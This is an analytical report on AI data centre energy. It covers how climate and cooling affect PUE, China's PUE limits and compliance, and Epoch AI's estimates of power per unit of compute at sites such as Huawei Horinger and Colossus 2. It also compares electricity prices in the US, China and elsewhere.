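Cooling is harder in hot air, and humidity makes it harder still by slowing evaporation. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists average PUEs by climate from a 2022 model by Lei and Masanet. The average is 1.20 in the cold zone representing the Pacific Northwest, 1.28 in a fairly dry zone in the central plains, and 1.42 in hot, humid Texas. At these averages, a data centre with 100 MW of IT power would draw 120, 128 and 142 MW respectively. A site in Texas would have to pay about 15% less per unit of electricity than one in the Pacific Northwest to have the same bill for the same chips.

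These are averages for whole climate zones, and they probably overstate the gap between new AI sites. Climate matters less with warm-water cooling, since a site that never needs its chiller has much the same PUE in Texas as in Oregon. PUE ranged only from 1.07 to 1.19 across all the climates and water temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tested.

A building's PUE also changes from hour to hour. On a cold night, outside air may do all the cooling. On a hot afternoon, the chiller has to run at full power, and it is less efficient because it is pushing heat into hotter air. The grid connection has to cover the worst hour, even though the electricity bill depends on the yearly average. For example, a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.15 over the year, but 1.35 on its hottest afternoon, would need a 135 MW connection, and on most days at least 20 MW would be spare. Masanet points out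 that operators can reduce this peak by storing chilled water in tanks and using it when the grid is under most strain.

Estimates of peak PUE vary. Epoch AI uses 1.4, the average of 1.44 from an Uptime Institute sample of sites over 30 MW and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis for AI sites with Nvidia chips. Newkirk and colleagues size the power supply for the 99th percentile of hourly PUE, plus a 5% margin. Their site with 100,000 H100s has a maximum IT load of about 106 MW and a design load of 131 MW, which implies a 99th-percentile PUE of about 1.17, excluding the margin. With Epoch AI's 1.4, the same chips would need 149 MW. Newkirk and colleagues' estimate is lower partly because they choose the most efficient cooling system for each location, which developers don't always do.

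Warm-water cooling may therefore do more to reduce the size of the grid connection than to lower the electricity bill. *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) compares it with chilled-water cooling at a simulated site in humid Tampa, Florida. The warm-water system had the higher PUE in 785 hours of the year (9%), by at most 0.023. All of those hours came in cool, dry weather with the computers at a quarter of full load, so they would not affect the size of the connection.

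### What a lower PUE saves

Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have published yearly averages of roughly 1.08 to 1.18 for their own fleets. At that level there is little overhead left to remove, but a site that starts at 1.4 can still save a good deal:

**Saving in facility power = 1 − (new PUE ÷ old PUE) = 1 − (1.1 ÷ 1.4) = 21%**

Lowering PUE from 1.4 to 1.1 cuts facility power from 140 to 110 MW at a site with 100 MW of IT power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and a load factor of 0.7, the operator saves about $147,000 a year for each megawatt of IT power. It could instead keep the 140 MW connection and install 27% more chips, which is probably worth more where connections are scarce. Both PUEs must be annual figures or both must be peak figures, because comparing one company's annual 1.1 with another's peak of 1.4 would exaggerate the saving.

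Replacing the chips saves more power than improving the building. Nvidia's GB200 racks need 44% less rated power than H100 servers for the same computing capacity, about twice the saving from cutting a site's ratio of total power to IT power from 1.4 to 1.1. The energy efficiency of AI supercomputers has improved by a factor of 1.34 a year over the long run, and at that rate ten months of progress saves as much as the better building. Chips can also keep improving, whereas a site at 1.1 could save at most another 9% by eliminating its overhead.

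Good cooling can't make up for the higher power use of Huawei's systems per unit of compute. At a PUE of 1.1, a thousand H100e of CloudMatrix need 2.27 MW of facility power, about twice the 1.13 MW that the same capacity in GB200 racks needs at a PUE of 1.4.

### China's limits and how far sites meet them

The Chinese government set national PUE limits in *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a 2024 action plan for greener data centres. By the end of 2025, new or expanded large data centres were to have a PUE of no more than 1.25. The limit was 1.2 for projects in the national hubs, the regions where the government wants to concentrate computing capacity. The plan also set a target of less than 1.5 for the average of all data centres. The Chinese text is clear, but some English accounts give looser limits. Uptime Institute's *China* (2025), for example, gives 1.3 for large sites and 1.25 for the hubs.

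China's target for average power usage effectiveness (PUE) was easier to meet than its limits for new sites. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports that the national average had already fallen from 1.54 to 1.48 by the end of an earlier three-year plan. In 经济日报, Chinese research director Li Mingyan says new data centres in the eight hubs are generally between 1.2 and 1.3, which puts most of them at or above the hub limit. The 306 sites that the government has recognised as green, presumably among the more efficient, averaged 1.25.

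Chongqing's government office (重庆市人民政府办公厅) reports a PUE of 1.3 for new data centres in 2025, with targets of 1.25 for 2026 and 1.2 for 2027. On that schedule, the city, which is part of a hub, will reach the national limit two years late.

China's largest data centres averaged a PUE of 1.34 at the end of 2025, according to the National Data Administration's figures in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). That average presumably includes older buildings, so it doesn't show how many new ones complied. In Uptime Institute's 2025 survey, 35% of Chinese sites less than ten years old had a PUE below 1.3 and 84% were below 1.5, but few Chinese operators responded.

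The limits do have some force. Officials review a project's energy efficiency before approving it, and the action plan calls for work on higher electricity prices for inefficient sites. 工业和信息化部's *数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), the industry ministry's handbook for inspectors, sets out how to calculate a site's PUE from measurements. In Beijing, under 北京市经济和信息化局's *北京市存量数据中心优化工作方案*, existing sites that use at least 5 GWh a year must meet a PUE limit of 1.35, and the city pays up to 1,200 yuan per tonne of coal equivalent saved by a retrofit.

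Local governments are now extending the rules. Shanghai's plan for 2026 to 2030 limits all new computing facilities to a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2, according to 钛媒体's *上海：提升数据中心项目能效准入门槛*. 钛媒体's *广东：实施存量数据中心优化行动* reports that Guangdong, in the hot and humid south, will set limits that suit its own climate. Local limits are sensible if many sites still use chillers, since a single national limit is much easier to meet in Inner Mongolia than in Guangdong.

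Germany will require a PUE of 1.2 from sites that open after 2026, but Uptime Institute notes that they have two years after opening to reach it. The delay matters because a half-empty building usually has a high PUE. Its lights, pumps and transformers use power before most of the servers arrive.

### Where PUE misleads

Anything that increases IT power can improve a site's PUE, and server fans are the best-known example. Suppose a hall's servers draw 1,000 kW, including 100 kW for fans, and cooling and losses take another 200 kW. The PUE is 1.20. If liquid cooling replaces the fans and nothing else changes, IT power falls to 900 kW and total power falls from 1,200 to 1,100 kW. The site uses 8% less electricity, but its PUE rises to 1.22.

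Warmer cooling water lowers the PUE because the chiller runs less, but it also makes the chips hotter, so they leak more current and draw more power. Zhang and colleagues found that, with current chips and evaporative towers, total energy use was lowest with water at 31 °C in Hong Kong and 21 °C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, PUE kept falling while total consumption rose, so an operator whose permit depends on PUE has a reason to run the water warmer than the temperature that uses the least energy.

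Inefficient chips don't worsen the ratio either, because all the electricity they use counts as IT power, even if they are old and need several times as much as newer chips for the same work.

### Electricity against water

PUE also excludes water use. Evaporative towers often use less electricity than chillers or dry coolers because evaporation removes much of the heat. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, the towers consumed between 0.38 and 2.63 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of IT energy, with a median of 1.2. At the median, a site that draws an average of 70 MW of IT power would use about 740 million litres a year. That is the indoor water use of about 3,900 average American homes, based on Masanet's figure of 522 litres a day per home.

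Water use matters more in some places than in others. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used 29% of the city's water in 2021. Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an average temperature of about 6 °C, which is very well suited to free cooling. But most sites in its data centre cluster use evaporative systems, and Uptime Institute describes the area's water stress as extremely high.

Dry cooling saves water on site, but power stations may use water to generate any extra electricity it needs. Masanet puts this at zero to just under 5 litres per kilowatt-hour for most types of plant, excluding hydropower, for which estimates vary enormously. If a dry cooler adds 0.1 to the PUE, generating the extra electricity uses at most half a litre of water per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, which is less than half of what the median evaporative tower uses. Dry cooling therefore usually saves water overall.

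For warm-water racks, dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in 76% of the combinations of climate and water temperature that Zhang and colleagues tested, because the evaporative tower's spray pumps ran all the time in their model. That figure counts every water temperature from 20 to 50 °C equally, but today's systems typically run at about 30 °C, where evaporation still has an advantage in many climates. Operators can save water by spraying only in warm weather. Starting the spray at 20 °C instead of 1 °C cut median water use by 70%, and starting it at 30 °C cut it by 98%.

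## Measured power use at US and Chinese sites

Estimates for whole sites show about the same gap between US and Chinese hardware as the chip specifications do. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, needs about 2.1 MW of IT power per thousand H100e, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee needs about 0.85 MW. Epoch AI estimated both figures from satellite images, company statements and chip data, not meter readings. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that its power figures are the most a site can draw, which may be more than it actually uses.

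### From cooling units to chips

The equipment that removes a data centre's heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat each unit can remove. For this it uses a statistical model that it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. IT power then follows from a short formula:

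**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also remove but which doesn't count as IT power.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates that the towers can remove a total of 210.5 MW of heat. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, every three gallons per minute remove about 4.4 kW of heat, so the permitted flow corresponds to about 212 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

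Epoch AI has found the actual cooling capacity of only two sites, and the model's estimate nearly matched it at both. At sites where Epoch AI had another estimate of power for comparison, the model gave between 77 and 118% of that estimate. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same data. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a single building, far too much for its size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside.

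Epoch AI then estimates computing capacity. If the owner has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI adds up their rated speeds. Otherwise it assumes the building holds the chips the owner was acquiring about three months before it opened, such as Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025. To estimate the number of chips, it divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server and network.

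### Huawei's Horinger campus

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, applied this method to one of the largest AI sites in China. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. In the North zone, one building has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and its neighbour has no visible cooling equipment. Modern AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry-average power density, so Cottier and Bye concluded from the limited cooling that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out. The South and West zones each have two finished buildings with many more cooling units. Together, the four have enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

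A finished building may still be empty, so Cottier and Bye also looked for signs of activity. One image appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, the tower fans have coloured ghost images around them, which indicates they were turning. Three of the four buildings have shown signs of operation. The fourth was complete but not yet running in September 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to start by December.

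Epoch AI estimates 170 MW for the three operating buildings and 216 MW for all four, well below the 286 MW that the cooling could support. The difference seems to arise because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported rack occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area (76% of 286 MW is 217 MW). If Huawei's AI buildings are fuller than the rest of the district, the site could use up to a third more power and hold up to a third more chips.

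Cottier and Bye inferred the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that each chip went into service four months after its sale. On that basis, the first building holds mostly Ascend 910Cs, with some older 910Bs, and the others hold only 910Cs. The operating total is about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. Cottier and Bye consider this share plausible, but the check is loose because 6% or 17% would also be plausible for a flagship site.

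Dividing 170 MW by the ends of the interval gives 1.2 and 4.7 MW per thousand H100e. The ratio is probably less uncertain than that, because the interval presumably includes uncertainty about the site's power. An overestimate of the power would raise the chip count by the same percentage and leave the ratio unchanged.

### Colossus 2

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the site's IT power at 946 MW and its computing capacity at 1,112,000 H100e as of June 2026. The site has about 14 times Horinger's computing capacity with 5.6 times the power, so Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power per unit of compute. With hardware as efficient as Colossus 2's, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100e, so most of the gap in computing capacity comes from the difference in the sites' size.

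Colossus 2 has since grown, and Epoch AI now puts it at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, 18 times Horinger's capacity. It has overtaken Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest known AI data centre by IT power. Its power per unit of compute is almost unchanged, at 0.84 MW per thousand H100e.

The evidence for this ratio is unusually good, because the owner disclosed both chips and power. In its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, SpaceX described three stages:

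| Stage | Chips | "Compute power" | IT power per thousand H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 MW | 0.86 MW |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 0.90 MW |
| Expansion | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | 0.82 MW |

Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean the power of the servers and adds its usual 14% for networking, which brings the three stages to 830 × 1.14 = 946 MW. If SpaceX meant all IT power, including networking, the total would be 830 MW and the ratio 0.75. The cooling equipment in the satellite images would support about 850 MW of IT power, and the site's power supply about 900 MW. Both figures fall between 830 and 946 MW, so they don't show which interpretation is right.

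### Fourteen sites compared

The table uses Epoch AI's directory entries for Horinger and Colossus 2, along with *Google Pryor (North)*, *Google Mesa*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Google New Albany*, *Google Bristow*, *Colossus 1*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *Amazon Madison Mega Site*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Alibaba Zhangbei*. The figures for Envision Galaxy Ulanqab and Huawei Wuhu come from the directory's change log, *AI data centers updates*.

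| Site | Country | Chips | IT power (MW) | Thousand H100e | MW per thousand H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pryor (North) | US | TPU v5e, v5p | 368 | 637 | 0.58 |
| Google Mesa | US | TPU v5p, v6e | 183 | 290 | 0.63 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | US | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2 (June 2026) | US | Nvidia B200, B300 | 946 | 1,112 | 0.85 |
| Google New Albany | US | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e | 333 | 324 | 1.0 |
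| Google Bristow | US | TPU v5e, v5p, v6e, v7 | 238 | 210 | 1.1 |
| Colossus 1 | US | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276 | 1.2 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | US | Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818 | 1.3 |
| Amazon Madison | US | Trainium2 | 284 | 214 | 1.3 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | China | Ascend 910C | 221 | 123 | 1.8 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Ascend 910B, 910C | 170 | 81 | 2.1 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | China | Not listed | 118 | 48 | 2.5 |
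| Huawei Wuhu | China | Ascend 910B, 910C, 950PR; Nvidia H20 | 197 | 53 | 3.7 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | China | Nvidia H20 | 169 | 32 | 5.3 |

Every Chinese site in the table needs more power per unit of compute than every US site. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so these are not typical data centres. Epoch AI estimates that its whole database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%.

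The figure for Pryor looks too low for the chips on its list. Epoch AI puts the first building, in operation since July 2024, at 53 MW and 26,000 H100e, or about 2 MW per thousand H100e. The second, which opened in September 2026, adds 315 MW and 611,000 H100e, or 0.52 MW per thousand. If both buildings held the same TPU v5e and v5p chips, their ratios would be similar. The second building presumably has newer chips that are missing from the list, unless the estimate of its computing capacity is too high.

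### Chip age and country

Google's campuses help to separate the effect of a chip's age from that of its country, because the owner and the country stay the same while the chips change. Epoch AI's figures for New Albany in Ohio, and Epoch AI's for Bristow in Virginia, give running totals as each building opens. Subtracting each total from the next gives a figure for every building:

| Building | In operation by | IT power (MW) | Thousand H100e | MW per thousand H100e |
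|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Albany 1 | April 2024 | 67 | 34 | 2.0 |
| New Albany 2 | September 2024 | 77 | 39 | 2.0 |
| New Albany 3 | June 2025 | 78 | 95 | 0.82 |
| New Albany 4 | October 2025 | 111 | 156 | 0.71 |
| Bristow 1 | April 2024 | 87 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Bristow 2 | April 2025 | 87 | 76 | 1.1 |
| Bristow 3 | May 2026 | 64 | 90 | 0.71 |

Google's 2024 buildings need about as much power per unit of compute as Horinger. At New Albany, power per unit of compute fell by a factor of 2.8 in 18 months, slightly more than the difference between Horinger and Colossus 2. This is much faster than the long-run improvement of 1.34 times a year, so some of the drop probably reflects how well particular chips handle 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI also assigned chips to each building in its data partly by opening date, so a building's age itself affects its figure.

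Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older site in Memphis, provides a cleaner comparison because Elon Musk disclosed its chips. According to Epoch AI, it had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in February 2025. These provided 200,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and used 278 MW of IT power, or 1.39 MW per thousand H100e. The 30,000 B200s added in July provided another 76,000 H100e and used 62 MW, or 0.82 MW per thousand H100e. The newer generation of Nvidia chips therefore used about 40% less power for the same amount of computing.

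The change in power per unit of compute is smaller at Amazon's New Carlisle site. Epoch AI estimates that the first 16 buildings need 1.33 MW per thousand H100e, and that the two opened in October 2026 need 0.96 MW. The ratio is also 0.96 MW for the buildings that Amazon plans to fill with its newer Trainium3 chips, so Epoch AI appears to have assumed Trainium3 for the two latest buildings, although its entry lists only Trainium2 at the site today.

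Chinese sites need more power per unit of compute than US sites even when the buildings are equally new. Horinger's operating buildings opened between June 2025 and August 2026. Over the same months, Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI opened buildings that need about 0.7 to 1.3 MW per thousand H100e. Horinger needs three times as much as the most efficient of these, but only 1.6 times as much as Amazon's buildings with Trainium2. Comparing Chinese sites only with those that use Nvidia chips therefore overstates China's disadvantage against some of the largest US sites.

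Country seems to matter mainly because export controls limit which chips Chinese sites can buy. These figures don't suggest that Chinese operators build worse data centres, but they would hardly show a difference in building quality, because IT power leaves out most of the cooling and electrical losses.

### Zhangbei and Wuhu

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses an older version of Epoch AI's data, which differs on which sites are least efficient. Its list implies 1.0 MW per thousand H100e at Colossus 2, 2.8 MW at Alibaba's site in Zhangbei and 3.1 MW at Google Pryor, so the least efficient site listed is American.

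Those figures may be facility power, which already includes cooling. At Colossus 2, 0.85 MW of IT power with a PUE of 1.2 would also give about 1.0 MW. If the figures are facility power, multiplying them by a PUE counts the cooling twice.

Zhangbei's power use per unit of compute has since nearly doubled. Epoch AI now puts the site at 169 MW of IT power and 32,000 H100e, or 5.3 MW per thousand H100e, and estimates that it uses Nvidia's slowed-down H20 chips. An H20 provides at most 0.16 H100e, so the site would need at least 200,000 of them. Each would then have at most about 0.85 kW of IT power, which is less than an H100 needs, so the site's high power use per unit of compute comes from the chips' low speed.

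Epoch AI inferred that the chips are H20s from satellite images, its cooling model and chip efficiency, and it cites no chip count from Alibaba. The images provide some good evidence about timing. In December 2025, some chillers had snow in their fan openings, which warm air would have melted, so those chillers were probably off. But images of a roof can't identify the chips underneath. The same 169 MW would support about 94,000 H100e with Huawei's 910C, at the ratio Epoch AI uses for Ulanqab, or about 200,000 with Nvidia's B300.

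The estimated power per unit of compute at Huawei's campus in Wuhu depends heavily on which chips the site is assumed to hold. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI lowered its count of 910Cs there from about 101,000 to 23,000 and added 910Bs, 950PRs and about 84,000 H20s. This cut the campus's estimated computing capacity from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e, while its estimated IT power fell only from 199 to 197 MW. The ratio therefore rose from 2.1 to 3.7 MW per thousand H100e.

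Six days later, Cottier and Bye still named Wuhu as one of two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The revised figure puts Wuhu well below Horinger, leaving Ulanqab as the only site larger than Horinger.

### How independent the ratios are

When Epoch AI derives the number of chips from a site's power, the ratio of power to compute depends only on the power and speed it assumes for each chip. Matching ratios in the entries are a clear sign of this, because separate measurements of real buildings would hardly agree so closely. VNET's campus in Ulanqab opened in stages, and in Epoch AI's figures every stage comes to 1.8 MW per thousand H100e, including one planned for 2027. Amazon's campus in Mississippi and the first 16 buildings at New Carlisle both come to 1.33 MW per thousand H100e.

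Ulanqab and Horinger should also have nearly the same ratio, since Epoch AI assumes 910Cs at both. Horinger has a few 910Bs too, but they explain little of the difference, because its later buildings have only 910Cs and still come to almost 2.1 MW. The figures imply about 1.37 kW of IT power per 910C at Ulanqab and 1.54 kW at Horinger, so Epoch AI evidently used different assumptions for the same chip. The gap of about 12% gives some idea of how uncertain those assumptions are, but it doesn't show which site is more efficient.

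For the same reason, Horinger's 2.1 MW doesn't confirm the 2.06 MW calculated for Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system. CloudMatrix needs about 1.56 kW per chip, and Horinger's figures give almost exactly the same value, so both results may come from the same estimate of the system's power.

Owners have disclosed chip numbers at several of the US sites, including Colossus 1 in Musk's figures and Colossus 2 in SpaceX's filing. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which Epoch AI found consistent with the first seven buildings at New Carlisle. At Abilene, the developer Crusoe reported the power capacity and the number of chips. Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power there, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW per building.

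The entries for Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei have no such disclosures for operating buildings. The closest is a report that Horinger's next building can hold 100,000 AI chips.

Epoch AI has also used outside information to correct some of its US estimates. Its *Changelog* records that a post by Oracle in April 2026 implied only 200 MW was running at Abilene, so Epoch AI lowered its figure for the site's current capacity. After an industry expert explained that several buildings at Meta's Prometheus site did not contain AI chips, Epoch AI cut the planned total there from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e. Similar mistakes about Chinese sites may last longer because there are fewer documents to check the estimates against.

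Colossus 2 is the best check on the method. SpaceX's figures give 0.82 to 0.90 MW per thousand H100e for the three stages, while Nvidia's specifications give 0.81 to 0.83 MW. The specifications of Nvidia's recent chips are therefore a good guide to the power an owner plans for.

Actual power draw may be lower than estimated. The H100 server at Brookhaven never drew more than about 8.5 kW. Adding 14% for networking gives 1.21 MW per thousand H100e, compared with the 1.39 MW that Epoch AI uses for the H100s and H200s at Colossus 1. Anthropic, which rents that site, gave its power as more than 300 MW, also somewhat below Epoch AI's 340 MW. Huawei's systems may also draw less than estimated, and if the percentage is similar, the gap between Horinger and Colossus 2 stays at about 2.5 times.

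## What data centres pay for electricity in different countries

Newkirk and colleagues put the industrial price of electricity at 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) in Houston and 18.5 cents in south-eastern California. That difference within the United States is larger than the gap people usually quote between the United States and China. Published prices for Chinese data centres run from about 3 to 6 cents per kWh, and the US prices used for comparison run from 7 to 9 cents. Whether Chinese operators pay half the American price or less depends mostly on which Chinese sites and which parts of the bill the figure covers.

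### The parts of a delivered price

The energy part of a bill pays power stations for the electricity they generate. In much of the United States and Europe, a wholesale market sets a price for each hour of the following day. The most expensive power station needed in a given hour usually sets the price that all the stations receive for that hour.

Power plants receive capacity payments for being available when demand peaks, separate from what they earn by selling energy. PJM, the grid operator for Northern Virginia and for all or part of 13 states, buys capacity in auctions. Texas has no such auction, so its generators have to recover the cost of being available from very high energy prices in the few hours when power is scarce.

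Network charges pay for the high-voltage transmission lines that carry power over long distances and for the local distribution network. A large data centre often connects directly to the transmission lines, so it may avoid some of the distribution charges that smaller customers pay.

Governments then add taxes and levies, some of which fund renewable energy or help for poorer households. Value added tax (VAT) matters less to a data centre than to a household, because businesses can usually reclaim it. Zhou and Zou describe a British decision to cut VAT on household electricity from 5% to zero starting in October 2026, which does not make electricity cheaper for data centres.

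Capacity charges and many network charges depend on a site's draw in megawatts, so a price per MWh has to spread them over the site's yearly consumption:

**Delivered price per MWh = energy price + yearly charges per MW ÷ (8,760 × load factor) + taxes and levies per MWh**

PJM's latest capacity price is $325 per megawatt per day, or about $118,600 per megawatt per year. This adds about $19 per MWh (1.9 cents per kWh) for a site with a load factor of 0.7, and $13.50 per MWh for a site that runs at full power all year.

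### Why prices for the same place differ

In California, the wholesale price can be far below what customers pay. *Optimal Scheduling of Multi-Site AI Data Centers in Day-Ahead Markets* (2026) uses hourly 2025 prices for Silicon Valley, Los Angeles and San Diego, which averaged $39 per MWh, or 3.9 cents per kWh. Silicon Valley was the most expensive at $43, and Los Angeles averaged $35. Midday solar power pushed the price below zero in at least one of the three places on 102 days.

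The industrial price of 18.5 cents in south-eastern California is more than five times the wholesale price in Los Angeles. Differences in location, and perhaps in year, can hardly explain a gap that large, so most of a Californian industrial electricity bill evidently covers things other than wholesale energy.

The distinction also affects how much an operator can save by running its computers when power is cheap. The Californian study simulates three sites with 210,000 AI chips and an average draw of about 190 MW. If the operator ignored prices, a year's electricity would cost $65.3 million at wholesale. Moving work between hours and sites would cut that to $61.4 million, a saving of 6%. At 18.5 cents per kWh, the same sites would pay about $308 million, so saving $4 million would cut the bill by little more than 1%. The saving may also shrink as more operators shift their work to cheap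 hours. *The Cheap Hours Don't Stay Cheap* (2026) models 11 data centres in Texas that change electricity prices and the load on power lines when they do this.

A power-purchase agreement is a contract between a customer and a generator. According to the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), AI-related companies signed such agreements for 7.1 GW of existing nuclear capacity between 2024 and early 2026. The agreements usually bind the buyer for up to 25 years, and their details are often private. A published price typically covers only the output of one plant, so the customer must also pay for the network and for power from elsewhere when the plant produces too little.

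Comparisons also use the levelised cost of energy, which is a plant's lifetime cost divided by the energy it delivers, with both discounted to present value. It is the average price a generator must earn to break even. A data centre may pay much more, particularly for solar power, because it also needs electricity at night.

Official averages for industrial customers come closest to a delivered price, but they combine data centres with steelworks, food factories and many smaller users. A new data centre may pay less than the average because it draws power steadily at high voltage, or more if the utility charges it for new substations and lines. Newkirk and colleagues leave out those upgrades, so they describe their grid prices as a lower bound.

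| Type of figure | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale price | Energy only | 3.9 cents per kWh in three Californian markets, 2025 |
| Capacity price | Availability at peak demand | 1.9 cents per kWh in PJM at a load factor of 0.7 |
| Contract price | Usually energy from one plant | Often private |
| Levelised cost | The generator's own lifetime cost | Often used to compare Chinese and US wind or solar |
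| Industrial price | Most or all of the bill, averaged over many customers | 5.5 cents in Houston, 18.5 cents in south-eastern California |

Comparing figures from different rows can suggest a price gap between countries that doesn't exist. Someone who compared a Californian wholesale price of 3.9 cents with a Houston industrial price of 5.5 cents would conclude that California had cheaper power.

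### Fuel, networks and government

Newkirk and colleagues attribute part of the variation in US electricity prices to the price of natural gas. Gas-fired plants set the wholesale price in most US markets, so places with cheap gas tend to have cheap grid power. Industrial customers in East Texas and Georgia pay less than 6 cents per kWh.

The earlier example site, with 1 MW of IT power, uses about 7,360 MWh a year. That electricity would cost about $405,000 at the Houston price and $1.36 million at the Californian price. Any plausible difference in cooling between two modern buildings would change the bill by much less.

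Fuel explains much of the difference between countries as well. Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Japan depend heavily on imported gas, and gas plants often set their wholesale prices. The United States produces its own gas and usually pays much less for it. Norway and Sweden generate most of their power from hydropower, nuclear and wind, so gas affects their prices mainly through cables to neighbouring countries. Governments in the Gulf states generally set electricity tariffs and supply power stations with fuel below the export price, so a low tariff there may reflect a subsidy as well as low production costs.

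Differences in electricity prices between countries can change quickly. The IEA found that household electricity prices rose faster than general inflation between January 2019 and December 2025 in the European Union, the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States. In the European Union, prices often rose while demand was flat or falling, which suggests that the 2022 energy crisis caused the increases, not new consumers. An average from 2022 or 2023 would therefore exaggerate Europe's normal disadvantage. Exchange rates also distort comparisons, since a European tariff that stays the same in euros becomes 10% more expensive in dollars if the euro gains 10%.

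Network costs and public charges can affect electricity prices more than fuel costs do. In California, for example, utilities have to maintain long lines through areas with a high wildfire risk, and their customers also fund several public programmes. Cheap midday solar power does little to reduce these costs.

### The claim that China pays half as much

Some Chinese data centres pay less than half of US power rates, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in Particle.news' *Cheap Power From China's Expanding Grid Recasts the AI Race*. In China Daily (2026), Lin Boqiang of Xiamen University describes low-cost electricity as a strategic asset that Beijing uses to power its data centres.

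The word "some" is important, because a low price at a few favoured sites is compatible with a much higher national average. Taking the ends of the published range for China and four US prices gives very different ratios:

| Chinese price | Houston, 5.5 cents | US quote, 7 cents | US quote, 9 cents | South-eastern California, 18.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents | 55% | 43% | 33% | 16% |
| 6 cents | 109% | 86% | 67% | 32% |

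If Chinese data centres pay 3 cents, the claim is right or nearly right everywhere in the United States. Houston is a slight exception, but Newkirk and colleagues state their costs in 2022 dollars, and adjusting for inflation since then would bring Houston to a little over 6 cents, about twice the low Chinese figure. If Chinese data centres pay 6 cents, the claim holds only against very expensive places such as California, and a Chinese site would have no clear advantage over Houston. The dispute is therefore mainly about how many Chinese data centres pay close to 3 cents.

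The right American comparison also depends on what the 3 cents includes. If it is the price of energy under a contract with a wind or solar farm, the comparison should be with a wholesale or contract price. The Chinese price would be about a quarter below California's wholesale average of 3.9 cents. If the 3 cents covers the whole bill, an American industrial price is a fair comparison.

### Cheap power in western China, expensive power on the coast

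Electricity prices are likely to be very low in parts of western and northern China. Inner Mongolia has strong wind, plenty of sun and coal, and relatively few people to use the power. Particle.news reports that the region has more than 100 data centres in operation or development. Huawei's Horinger campus and the large sites in Ulanqab are there, so the low end of the price range may well apply to China's biggest known AI sites.

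China's government has encouraged this concentration through its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which steers data centres towards rural western regions with more renewable energy and lower temperatures, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (2025) from the Estonian research centre ICDS. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that China's current five-year energy plan treats data centres as a source of domestic demand for renewable power. A region with more wind and solar power than it can use or export has a reason to offer data centres a low price.

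Flowers and Thompson report in *Powering China's data centres* that the levelised cost of Chinese solar power has halved since 2020 and that of onshore wind has fallen by almost two-thirds. They expect little further decline. In the United States, the cost of renewable power rose slightly over the same period as companies moved supply chains home, and tariffs and the loss of federal support now add to it. These figures support the claim that Chinese generators can profitably sell at lower prices, but they don't show what data centres in China pay.

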